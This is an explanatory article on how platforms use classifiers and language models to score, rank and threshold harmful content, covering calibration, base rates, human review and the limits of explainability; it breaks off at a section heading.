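# Explainability and human review in AI ranking of harmful online content

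## What it means for AI to rank harmful content

Online platforms use machine-learning models called classifiers to estimate how likely a post, image, video or account is to be harmful. A classifier gives each item a score for each category of harm, such as terrorism, nudity or fraud. Ranking means putting items in order by that score, often combined with the severity of the harm and the expected audience size. Platforms use the ranking to decide what human reviewers look at first and what to show to fewer people.

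Suppose a user uploads a phone video of a street fight with an angry caption. The classifier gives it a high score for violence and low scores for everything else. The platform has set thresholds in advance, each tied to an action the system takes when a score exceeds it. If the violence score is above the highest threshold, the system removes the video without human review. If the score is somewhat lower, the system flags the video as probably harmful and queues it for a reviewer before any final decision. The platform may also demote the video, which means showing it to fewer people without taking it down. Demoting a video without telling the user is called shadow banning. A video whose scores are all low stays up.

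In May 2023, a Pakistani news outlet shared on Facebook a speech in which a politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. The automated systems of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Policy specialists found that it did not, and Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent panel that reviews selected decisions, later agreed. The flags brought the video to people's attention, but people still had to judge what the speech meant.

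### Illegal, against the rules, or borderline

Some harmful content is illegal, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company's platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025.

Some content is lawful in most places but breaks a platform's own rules, as adult nudity does on Facebook and Instagram. Platforms also restrict content under local laws that their own rules would have allowed. Meta made over 27 million such restrictions in the second half of 2025.

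Borderline content is lawful and within the platform's rules, but the platform still judges it likely to cause harm. *The need for greater transparency* (Rogers, 2025) quotes Meta's definition of it as content that the rules do not prohibit but that comes "close to the lines drawn by those policies". Meta's examples include sensationalised claims about vaccines. Platforms usually demote such material, attach a warning label or cut off its advertising income.

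Demoting borderline content is hard to defend. Macdonald and Vaughan (2023), in *Moderating Borderline Content While Respecting Fundamental Values*, compare it to a speed limit. A driver doing 49 kilometres per hour where the limit is 50 has done nothing wrong. Closeness to a line cannot by itself justify a penalty, so platforms need a further reason for demoting a post, which they have struggled to state. Macdonald and Vaughan think a single definition of borderline content is hopeless because the term covers everything from gory images to misinformation, and they propose a list of separately defined types instead. Rogers also points out that one platform may ban what another treats as borderline, and that a platform's tolerance shifts with political events. This matters for scoring because a classifier learns its categories from examples that people have labelled, so its categories can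 be no clearer than theirs.

### Matching known items and classifying new ones

Platforms find harmful content in two ways, by recognising copies of items someone has already judged and by making predictions about items nobody has judged.

To recognise copies of known items, software converts an image or video into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with a database of hashes from those items. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, describe two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes colour, so a trivial edit prevents a match. A perceptual hash captures patterns in the visible features and ignores changes that a viewer would not notice, so near-copies get similar hashes. Perceptual hashes are less secure, however. They reveal something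 about the picture, so an attacker may be able to reconstruct the image from one. An attacker can also craft an image with the same hash as a company's logo and get it into the database, after which the platform blocks the logo.

The 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, tested matching at scale. The attacker broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Macdonald and colleagues report that in the next 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed another 300,000 that had got through. Matching stopped roughly four in five copies at upload. More than 800 visually distinct variants circulated, some made by people who kept re-editing the video to get past the filter.

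Matching cannot find a new video or a freshly written threat, so a platform needs a classifier for those. People label many examples as belonging to a category or not, and the model learns which features go with each label. It then predicts whether new items belong to the category. Facebook has used such a tool to score posts that may signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. The system automatically removes posts with a very high score and moves other high-scoring posts to the front of the reviewers' queue.

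Matching errors are easier to explain than classifier errors. When a match is wrong, an engineer can pull up the stored item and compare it with the upload, and anyone can check the resemblance that caused the flag. People can then identify the mistake, for instance that someone put the wrong item in the database or that a journalist reused terrorist footage in a news report. A classifier's score comes from patterns the model learned across its whole training set, so there is no stored original to compare with the upload, and the problem of opacity arises in full only with this method. Macdonald and colleagues caution that the distinction is sometimes one of degree, though they also quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's remark that hashing is "hardly AI, except under the broadest possible definition".

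### Black boxes and two kinds of error

A system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. Explainability is the degree to which people can get true and usable reasons for a system's output. A reason can easily have one of these qualities without the other. "Your post scored 0.93 for incitement" may be true, but the user learns nothing from it. The user can work with "Your post contains the word *hang*", but that word may have had little to do with the score.

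Opacity matters more because classifiers make two kinds of mistake: false positives, where they flag an item that does not belong to the harm category, and false negatives, where they miss a harmful item. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, cites internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. According to these documents, Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time, and the company's systems also missed hate speech in many cases.

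Meta's own recent figure sounds very different. The company says it mistakenly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items posted to Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of everything posted, most of which nobody would consider removing. It shows that the average post is unlikely to be removed by mistake, but it can't be used to work out how often removals are wrong. The upper limit is also large in absolute terms, since 0.1 percent of 200 billion items is 200 million. The leaked figure is old and covers only one language and one kind of harm. Errors that are rare overall can still be concentrated among particular groups of users.

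### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The obvious remedy for an unreliable score is to involve a person in the process, and it matters a good deal at what point. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, distinguished three approaches to human involvement.

With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. For example, a reviewer watches the street-fight video and chooses whether to remove it. With a human on the loop, the system removes videos by itself while staff monitor how it performs and can step in. With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

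A large platform can combine all of these. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's experts write the policies and evaluate the models, teams monitor the deployed systems for unexpected changes, and people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. The labels describe a person's place in the process but not how much influence they have, so a reviewer who approves whatever the system suggests is still formally in the loop.

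### Why platforms automate

The first reason is volume. According to 2023 figures that Macdonald and colleagues collected, every minute Facebook users shared 694,000 stories and YouTube users uploaded more than 500 hours of video. Watching all the YouTube uploads once, at normal speed, would require more than 30,000 people watching at any given time, around the clock.

Speed also matters, because harmful material can spread before anyone reports it. The first user report of the Christchurch video reached Facebook 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. By then someone had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan.

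Human review is also expensive. Meta could save billions of dollars a year by handing it to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 covered in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

Content moderation also harms moderators, who look at violent and degrading material all day, often for low pay. In the EFF article *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026), who are critics of automated moderation, count relief for these workers as its main benefit. However, they note that somebody has to look at similar material to train the models.

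None of this makes automation inevitable. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, grants that human and AI moderation both have serious problems, but attributes Meta's dilemma to the company's own decisions to grow its platforms to their present size. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it offers little help to a platform that already has billions of users and must still handle their uploads.

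### How far automation has gone

Platforms used spam filters, keyword lists and hash matching for limited purposes for years before they adopted classifiers on a large scale. Facebook publicly described using AI against extremist content in 2017, according to EFF. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content the company removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic sent moderators home while social media use surged, and platforms relied much more on automation. EFF argued at the time that the change should be temporary, but it became permanent.

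Until 2026, human reviewers judged much of what the classifiers flagged. That March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would reduce its use of outside moderation firms and rely on more advanced AI systems instead. Meta said the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the old ones handled about 80 languages. In early tests, the new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

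AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta's plan is narrower than that title suggests. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wants AI to take over more than 90 percent of the review workload by the end of the year, but only for specific content formats.

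Meta and its employees disagree about how well its AI moderation works. Heer quotes Meta employees who told the Guardian in November that "skeleton teams" now handled moderation, with some teams down by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they also said the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts can be true, because average performance across all content may improve while decisions in a less widely spoken language get worse.

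Meta's numbers change the argument about human review. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, defenders of human review cannot rely on overall accuracy alone. They have to show that people catch the particular errors that models make, or that someone who loses an account is owed a decision by a person who can give reasons for it. Defenders of automation also have a problem, because a good average does not explain to a user why the system removed a particular post. It remains an open question whether the system, the reviewer who sees its flag, or the people who set the thresholds should decide when nobody can explain the score.

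## How a post gets a harm score and a place in the queue

People influence a post's harm score and its place in the queue by labeling the examples the classifier learns from, deciding how much worse one harm is than another, and setting the thresholds.

### From labelled examples to a score

Good labels for training a classifier take a long time to produce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes the usual routine. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to fix the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold.

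Everyday moderation supplies more labels. Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology, so the classifier can learn to repeat errors that reviewers make often.

A model can only do arithmetic, so software first turns the post into numbers. It splits text into words or parts of words and gives each one a list of numbers. An image is already made up of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations, condenses these numbers into a single list called an embedding. Posts with similar content get similar embeddings, even if they share few words or pixels.

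In the last step, the network multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The sum, *z*, can be any number, so the network converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

Training sets the weights. The software scores a labelled example, measures how far the score is from the label (1 for a violation, 0 for anything else), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. When someone uploads the street-fight video, the network scores it with the final weights. A large network can have billions of weights, which is one reason its scores are hard to interpret.

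### Calibration

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. If a classifier is calibrated, 80 percent of the posts it scores 0.8 for violence break the rule. If only 60 percent do, the classifier is overconfident, and a threshold of 0.8 will produce twice as many mistakes at that score as the people who chose it expected.

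*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderation models on about 1,400 items from seven public collections, roughly half of them harmful. All six general-purpose language models in the main comparison were overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, ranged from about 13 percentage points for the best models to 37 for the worst.

The standard correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide *z* by a fixed number, the temperature, before converting it into a score. They choose the temperature that fits best on held-back labelled items. With a temperature of 4, a *z* of 4 gives a score of 0.73 instead of 0.98. The best temperatures for the six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

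Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the posts, since it divides every sum by the same number. A platform therefore doesn't need calibration if it only sorts posts by score, but it does if it wants to act at "95 percent certainty" or multiply the score by something else, such as severity.

A calibrated model's confidence scores can still be poor at showing which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident and measured the error rate on the rest. For Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the error rate fell from 13.6 to 4.4 percent. For OLMo-2-7B, from the US research institute Ai2, it was still 24.7 percent, although the two models had almost the same calibration error.

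### Ranking by probability, severity and reach

Reviewers have time for only some flagged posts, so the order of the queue matters. Meta reports that its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were mild or clearly harmless. It now ranks posts by severity (how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks the rules.

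A simple way to combine these factors is to multiply them:

priority = probability of a violation × severity × expected views

Suppose post A is almost certainly an insult, post B may be a serious threat, and post C is probably a graphic video that is spreading fast.

| Post | Probability | Severity | Expected views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 500 | 1,500 |
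| C | 0.6 | 2 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The reviewer gets C first, then B, then A. Sorting by probability alone would give A, C, B. Post A has the highest probability but goes last, because few people will see it and it would do little harm to those who do.

The severity weights are human value judgements. No measurement shows that a threat is ten times as bad as an insult. Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined the total impact of harmful content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view, but conceded that Facebook could not compare the impact of terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse numerically. The company could only sort harms into categories and set priorities among them. A ranking formula still needs a number, and the choice of number can determine which posts get attention. If the platform gave threats a weight above 40 instead of 10, B would move ahead of C without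 any change to the classifier.

### How Meta put many scores on one scale

A large platform runs many classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from its nudity classifier may not mean the same as a 0.7 from its hate speech classifier. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta dealt with this in 2021, when about 15,000 reviewers were checking over 2 million items a day.

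Meta at first gave each type of violation its own model and a fixed share of the reviewers' time, which left it unable to respond when one type surged. It then moved to a single model that ranked everything using one embedding for the whole post. This model worked better overall but was less precise on particular violations than the specialised models. The 2021 system brought the specialised models back and made their scores comparable.

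It did so by converting each score into a prediction of severity and taking the highest prediction for each post. Avadhanula and colleagues call this calibration, but the scores are adjusted to match severity, not probability. Posts that break no rule have a severity of zero, so the prediction already takes account of the chance that a post is harmless. A 30 percent chance of a violation with severity 10, for example, amounts to a predicted severity of 3. The system then calculated what Meta calls the integrity value of removing the post:

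integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe posts with small audiences from sinking to the bottom of the queue. In the example above, any constant over 2,500 would put B ahead of C. Meta also ordered the queue by how fast each post's integrity value was changing, so that reviewers could reach a post while its audience was still growing.

The system received a post's true severity only if a person reviewed it. If it had sent reviewers only posts that already ranked high, it would never have detected that a model it had been discounting was now reliable. It therefore erred toward treating scores as reliable when it had little recent evidence about them. The method comes from the study of "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines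 that are largely untested.

The system updated its estimates every five minutes and gave older labels less weight, because users keep changing their wording to avoid detection. After the final of the 2021 European football championship, for instance, people used certain emojis to racially abuse Black players. The emojis were harmless in other contexts, and retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so engineers quickly wrote a new rule that looked for the emojis in posts about football. The system then learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give the rule.

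Meta compared the new system with the single-model ranking between 9 and 20 August 2021, over more than 2 million reviews. With the same reviewer capacity, the new system achieved 13 percent more integrity value. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 25.2 percent, so the real gain may have been tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the older system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new one. Integrity value depends on Meta's severity weights, so the test shows an improvement only by the company's own standard of harm.

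Later researchers have built on this design. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) says Meta's queues also account for how long a review will take. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) criticises optimising one item at a time. It proposes choosing combinations of measures for the whole platform and adjusting them as conditions change. This approach had the lowest overall losses in simulations, but real users may react differently from simulated ones.

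### Thresholds

Ranking determines which post a reviewer sees next. Platforms also set score thresholds at which they act on a post without waiting for a reviewer. Raising the threshold for removal reduces wrongful removals but leaves more harmful posts online.

Platforms rarely publish their thresholds, but the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz found one in internal Meta documents. According to his November 2025 report, which appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Likely scammers below that level could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an ad auction, which Meta called a "penalty bid". The threshold did not apply to removing individual ads.

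If the 95 percent is calibrated, 19 out of 20 advertisers scored at exactly that level are frauds and one is honest. A company that bans at 95 percent but not at 94 is therefore acting as if one wrongful ban were about as bad as letting 19 scammers continue.

Horwitz reports that money also played a part. According to a document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was told in the first half of 2025 not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective view. He also said penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. Meta reports removing over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before any user complained. These figures don't show how many scams came from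 advertisers whom the systems rated just under 95 percent.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because most posts are harmless, a classifier with a low error rate can still flag more harmless posts than harmful ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of these violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts. It would correctly flag 900 posts and wrongly flag 9,990.

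- It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful posts.
- It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless posts.
- Of its 10,890 flags, 900 are right, which is about 8 percent.

The classifier is good by most standards, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong because of the base-rate problem. When harm is rare, even a small error rate on harmless posts produces more false flags than there are harmful posts.

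The 0.1 percent in this example is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08 percent of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content 0.20 to 0.21 percent. These figures count views rather than posts, as Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains, so they are only roughly comparable to the example.

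The rarity of harmful posts also affects calibration. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, so that among posts scored 0.9, nine are harmful for every harmless one. On a platform where only one post in 1,000 is harmful, there would be nine harmful posts for every 999 harmless ones at the same score, so less than 1 percent of them would be harmful. Engineers therefore have to calibrate on the mix of posts that the platform gets.

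Precision is the share of removals that are correct. Meta puts its precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, far above the 8 percent of flags that were correct in the example. Removals can be this much more precise than raw flags because a platform can require a higher score before removing anything and send doubtful posts to people. To reach 91 percent by itself and still catch 900 violations, the classifier in the example could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 11,000.

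Roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook is a mistake, according to Meta's figure for precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta's claim that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of all posts did not include this figure. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates it by having people re-examine samples of the content it has acted on. When two people review the same item and disagree, a third decides. These reviewers also make mistakes, and the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement.

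### Classifying from a written policy

Until recently, a platform that changed a rule had to gather new labels and retrain its classifier, because a conventional classifier learns the rule from what posts labelled as violations have in common, not from the rule's text. A large language model can take the written policy as input along with the post and classify the post accordingly, so staff can apply a policy change by editing the text.

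In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that judge content against a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer supplies the policy and the content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A video-game forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating without first labelling thousands of them. The written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the verdict.

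OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger model, was correct on 46.3 percent of items, compared with 43.2 percent for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 52.2 percent for an internal OpenAI tool. On an easier public test from 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 82.9 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught.

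Conventional classifiers are still useful. OpenAI found that one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that works from the policy text. Language models are also slow and expensive to run on every post, so in some areas OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its slower model to examine. In some recent product launches, that model has still used as much as 16 percent of total computing power.

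A platform still needs a score it can use to rank posts and compare with a threshold, and language models that reason before answering do not readily provide one. Liu and colleagues give their models an instruction, the policy and the post, and use the probability the model assigns to the answer "violation" as the harm score. However, the model's written reasoning usually determines the answer before the model gives it, so the scores cluster near 0 and 1. Moving the threshold then has little useful effect because hardly any posts score in between.

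One remedy was to run the model several times on the same post and average the scores, which helped a little. The other was to have the model make a first decision, answer specific questions about the post, and then decide again. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, with the threshold set so that 90 percent of flags were right, the second remedy raised the share of violations caught from 5 to 59 percent. The scores had become far more useful for setting a threshold, though the model contained little new knowledge.

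Liu and colleagues also reduced the need for labels by using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each example and training makes the better ones more likely. With a few hundred examples, this often matched or beat conventional training on tens of thousands. This helps when rules are new or changing, because few labels exist for them.

Another recent design takes in written rules and past decisions but returns only a choice or a probability, with no written reasoning. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two such models, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Adding the five most similar past cases generally helped Jev identify which rule a post had broken. For Laya, adding past cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts. Jev's confidence was useful in several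 tests for choosing which posts to send to human reviewers, but it was not consistently calibrated.

Giving a model the rules does not guarantee that it will apply them as intended. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a written policy alone cannot fully govern a model's behaviour, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that results can depend on how the prompt is worded and formatted. In Hu's tests, rewording the instruction rarely changed whether a model leaned towards flagging too much or too little, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed that tendency in 4 of 12 tests, even though the task meant the same thing.

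Models given the same instruction also made very different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini did better, wrongly flagging 10 percent of the harmless items and missing 19 percent of the harmful ones. On a platform where one post in 1,000 is harmful, a 10 percent false-alarm rate would still produce far more false alarms than there are harmful posts. Ordinary posts should cause fewer false alarms than Hu's test items, though, because some of those were harmless but written to look harmful.

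Despite these weaknesses, language models now help with everyday enforcement on Facebook. Meta says it compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently outperforms the existing methods. In an early test, one system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta also credits language models with the fall in adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11 percent of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Changes this small are hard to interpret because the measurement also depends on people's labels. On Instagram, the same figure appeared to rise in late 2025 after Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

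## Why the score is hard to interpret

A model with 100,000 weights is easy to interpret if each weight belongs to a single word and has the same effect in every post. In a deep network, a weight's effect depends on the rest of the post. Platforms also make scores harder to interpret, for example through secrecy and constant retraining.

### Word lists and deep networks

The simplest text classifier is a weighted word list. Training gives every word a weight, and the model adds up the weights of the words in the post:

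*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the number of times a word occurs, each *w* is that word's weight, and *b* is a fixed starting value. The model, called logistic regression, turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the same formula that a neural network uses in its last step.

Suppose *b* is −3, "hang" has a weight of 2.5, "traitors" 1.5 and "parliament" −0.5, and all other words have a weight of zero. "Hang the traitors in parliament" then has a *z* of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. Without "hang", *z* falls to −2 and the score to 0.12. An engineer can fully explain the score to the post's author, because it is calculated only from *b* and the weights of the words in the post. The engineer can also see, without running any tests, that "hang" will wrongly add 2.5 to the *z* of a post about where to hang a picture.

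In a deep network, the effect of a word depends on the other words. For example, a single unit might compute max(0, *hang* + *traitors* − 1), where each word counts as 1 if it is in the post and 0 if it isn't. The unit outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so deleting either word from a post that contains both takes the output from 1 to 0. Each word seems responsible for the entire output, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit, and tools such as SHAP have to adopt a rule for dividing it.

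A real network has many thousands of units in layers, each layer working on the results of the one before. In a transformer, the design behind most current text classifiers, the layers also recalculate each word's numbers from those of the words around it. "Hang" therefore gets different numbers in a threat and in a news report, and no single weight records how much it raises the score. Pavlidis (2024) adds in *Unlocking the Black Box* that a network may learn features that people would not recognise, and that the results sometimes baffle its developers.

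*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* concedes that these networks are in one sense not opaque, since anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation. The paper distinguishes inference-opacity, when people cannot follow how an output came from an input, from training-opacity, when they cannot follow how the training data produced the network. A user asking why a post disappeared faces inference-opacity, while an engineer asking why the model learned to score posts in a certain dialect as more harmful faces training-opacity.

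### Where the opacity comes from

In a 2016 article, *How the machine "thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity. Companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to read them, and machine-learning models work in ways that don't fit human reasoning, so even experts with full access struggle to interpret them.

COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret but not especially complicated. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, judges from its documentation that people could interpret the model if the company revealed it. Removing opacity caused by secrecy requires publication, not an explanation method. Training and plain language help people who lack technical skill. Explanation methods address the model's complexity, and they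 help only if they are faithful, meaning that they report what actually drove the output.

In moderation, the final ranking often combines the outputs of several models with other factors. In Meta's 2021 system, a post could reach the top of the queue mainly because it was spreading fast, and an explanation of the hate speech classifier would not show that. The platform can solve this by logging which model and which other factors determined the post's place.

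Disputed labels are a deeper problem. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025), in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, merged three public collections into one of 48,049 posts labelled hateful or not. In one of the three, the original labellers had called 1,430 tweets hate speech and 19,190 merely offensive, but the merged set counts both groups as hateful. The offensive tweets make up 69 percent of the merged set's hateful class. If a classifier trained on these labels flags a post for swearing, a faithful explanation will point to the swearword. This can show that the flag is based on a doubtful label, but people still have to decide what counts as hate speech.

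Frequent retraining makes explanations go out of date. To explain a January removal to a user who appeals in March, a platform needs the January version of the model, so it has to keep old versions.

Platforms also keep details secret so that people can't game the rules. Rudin doubts this argument in general, arguing that if a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people who try to raise their score become better borrowers. This reasoning doesn't fit moderation well, because a scammer who learns which phrase triggers a flag can change the phrase and keep cheating. A faithful explanation makes this problem worse, since it identifies the cue to avoid.

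### Why context defeats simple models

A basic word list ignores word order. "The voters hate the extremists" and "The extremists hate the voters" contain the same words, so they get the same score whatever the weights are. Giving weights to pairs of neighbouring words would let these two sentences score differently, but the relevant context is often further away or outside the post.

When the Pakistani news outlet shared the politician's speech about hanging officials, its post contained the same violent words as a real threat. Irony can turn praise into an insult without changing the words. When members of a group reclaim a slur as a friendly term, the spelling stays the same, so a word list either flags the group's own conversations or misses the insult.

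Extremists exploit these weaknesses. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, uses the term "implicit extremist content" for messages that rely on coded language, irony, humour or cultural references. It prefers this to "borderline content", which it thinks lacks a clear link to a legal norm. ICCT's *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) lists five kinds of indicator:

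- concealed meaning, such as euphemisms, altered spellings or a misleading cover image
- links to extremist groups, shown by symbols, emojis or slogans
- distorted references to history or current events, such as denying established crimes
- implicit calls to action, such as an appeal to honour or self-defence
- presumed intent to cause harm, which a moderator usually has to infer

One of ICCT's examples is an AI-generated Dutch song against asylum centres. It contains racist caricatures and references to the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigrants displacing native populations. The references were implicit enough that the song did not explicitly break Spotify's terms, and it stayed in the charts.

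Implicit content is also hard to explain by pointing to parts of it. If a meme is harmful because insiders recognise a reference, highlighting one word or patch of the image won't show an outsider why the platform flagged it.

ICCT concludes that automated systems cannot reliably apply these indicators and that trained people must do it. It supports this with examples rather than a test of current systems. It also cites an MIT finding that 95 percent of AI implementations at companies fail, but that figure covers business projects in general. The analysis predates Meta's 2026 shift to more advanced AI, which may handle irony better than the older classifiers.

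Researchers can test how much a score depends on obvious words by removing them. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite 1,000 openly hateful tweets as insinuation, stereotype or code. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 375 in which the prejudice and its target were still clear. A word list built from the original tweets would find few matches in the rewritten ones.

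Deep networks can use context, but they don't always use it well. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa, a widely used transformer, to find toxic comments from news sites. It classified 94 percent of 4,000 test comments correctly. But only 316 of the comments were toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would have scored 92 percent. RoBERTa caught 196 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 others, including a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". Dhara and Sheth estimated how much each word contributed to the model's decisions. In the false alarms they examined, the model often relied on a single trigger word, such as a swearword or political term, as a word list would.

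### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her main example is a three-rule alternative to COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, but the two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

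An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin distrusts explanations added to a black box model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell which. It can also match the model's output while relying on different factors. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in US crime data, so an explanation based on race could closely match a model that never uses race.

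She also argues that a judge who doesn't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime can't properly combine that seriousness with the score. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a group has reclaimed a slur can't tell whether a score of 0.8 already reflects that. If the score came from a weighted word list, the reviewer could look up the slur's weight and discount it.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, it was able to correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. But she makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. She acknowledges that deep learning has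 brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability can be built into those models without losing accuracy.

Posts are mostly unstructured text and images. A pixel has no meaning on its own, and a word's meaning depends on its context, so a model has to construct useful features before it can apply any simple rule. Defenders of complex models argue that only deep networks construct these features well enough.

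### How much accuracy is at stake

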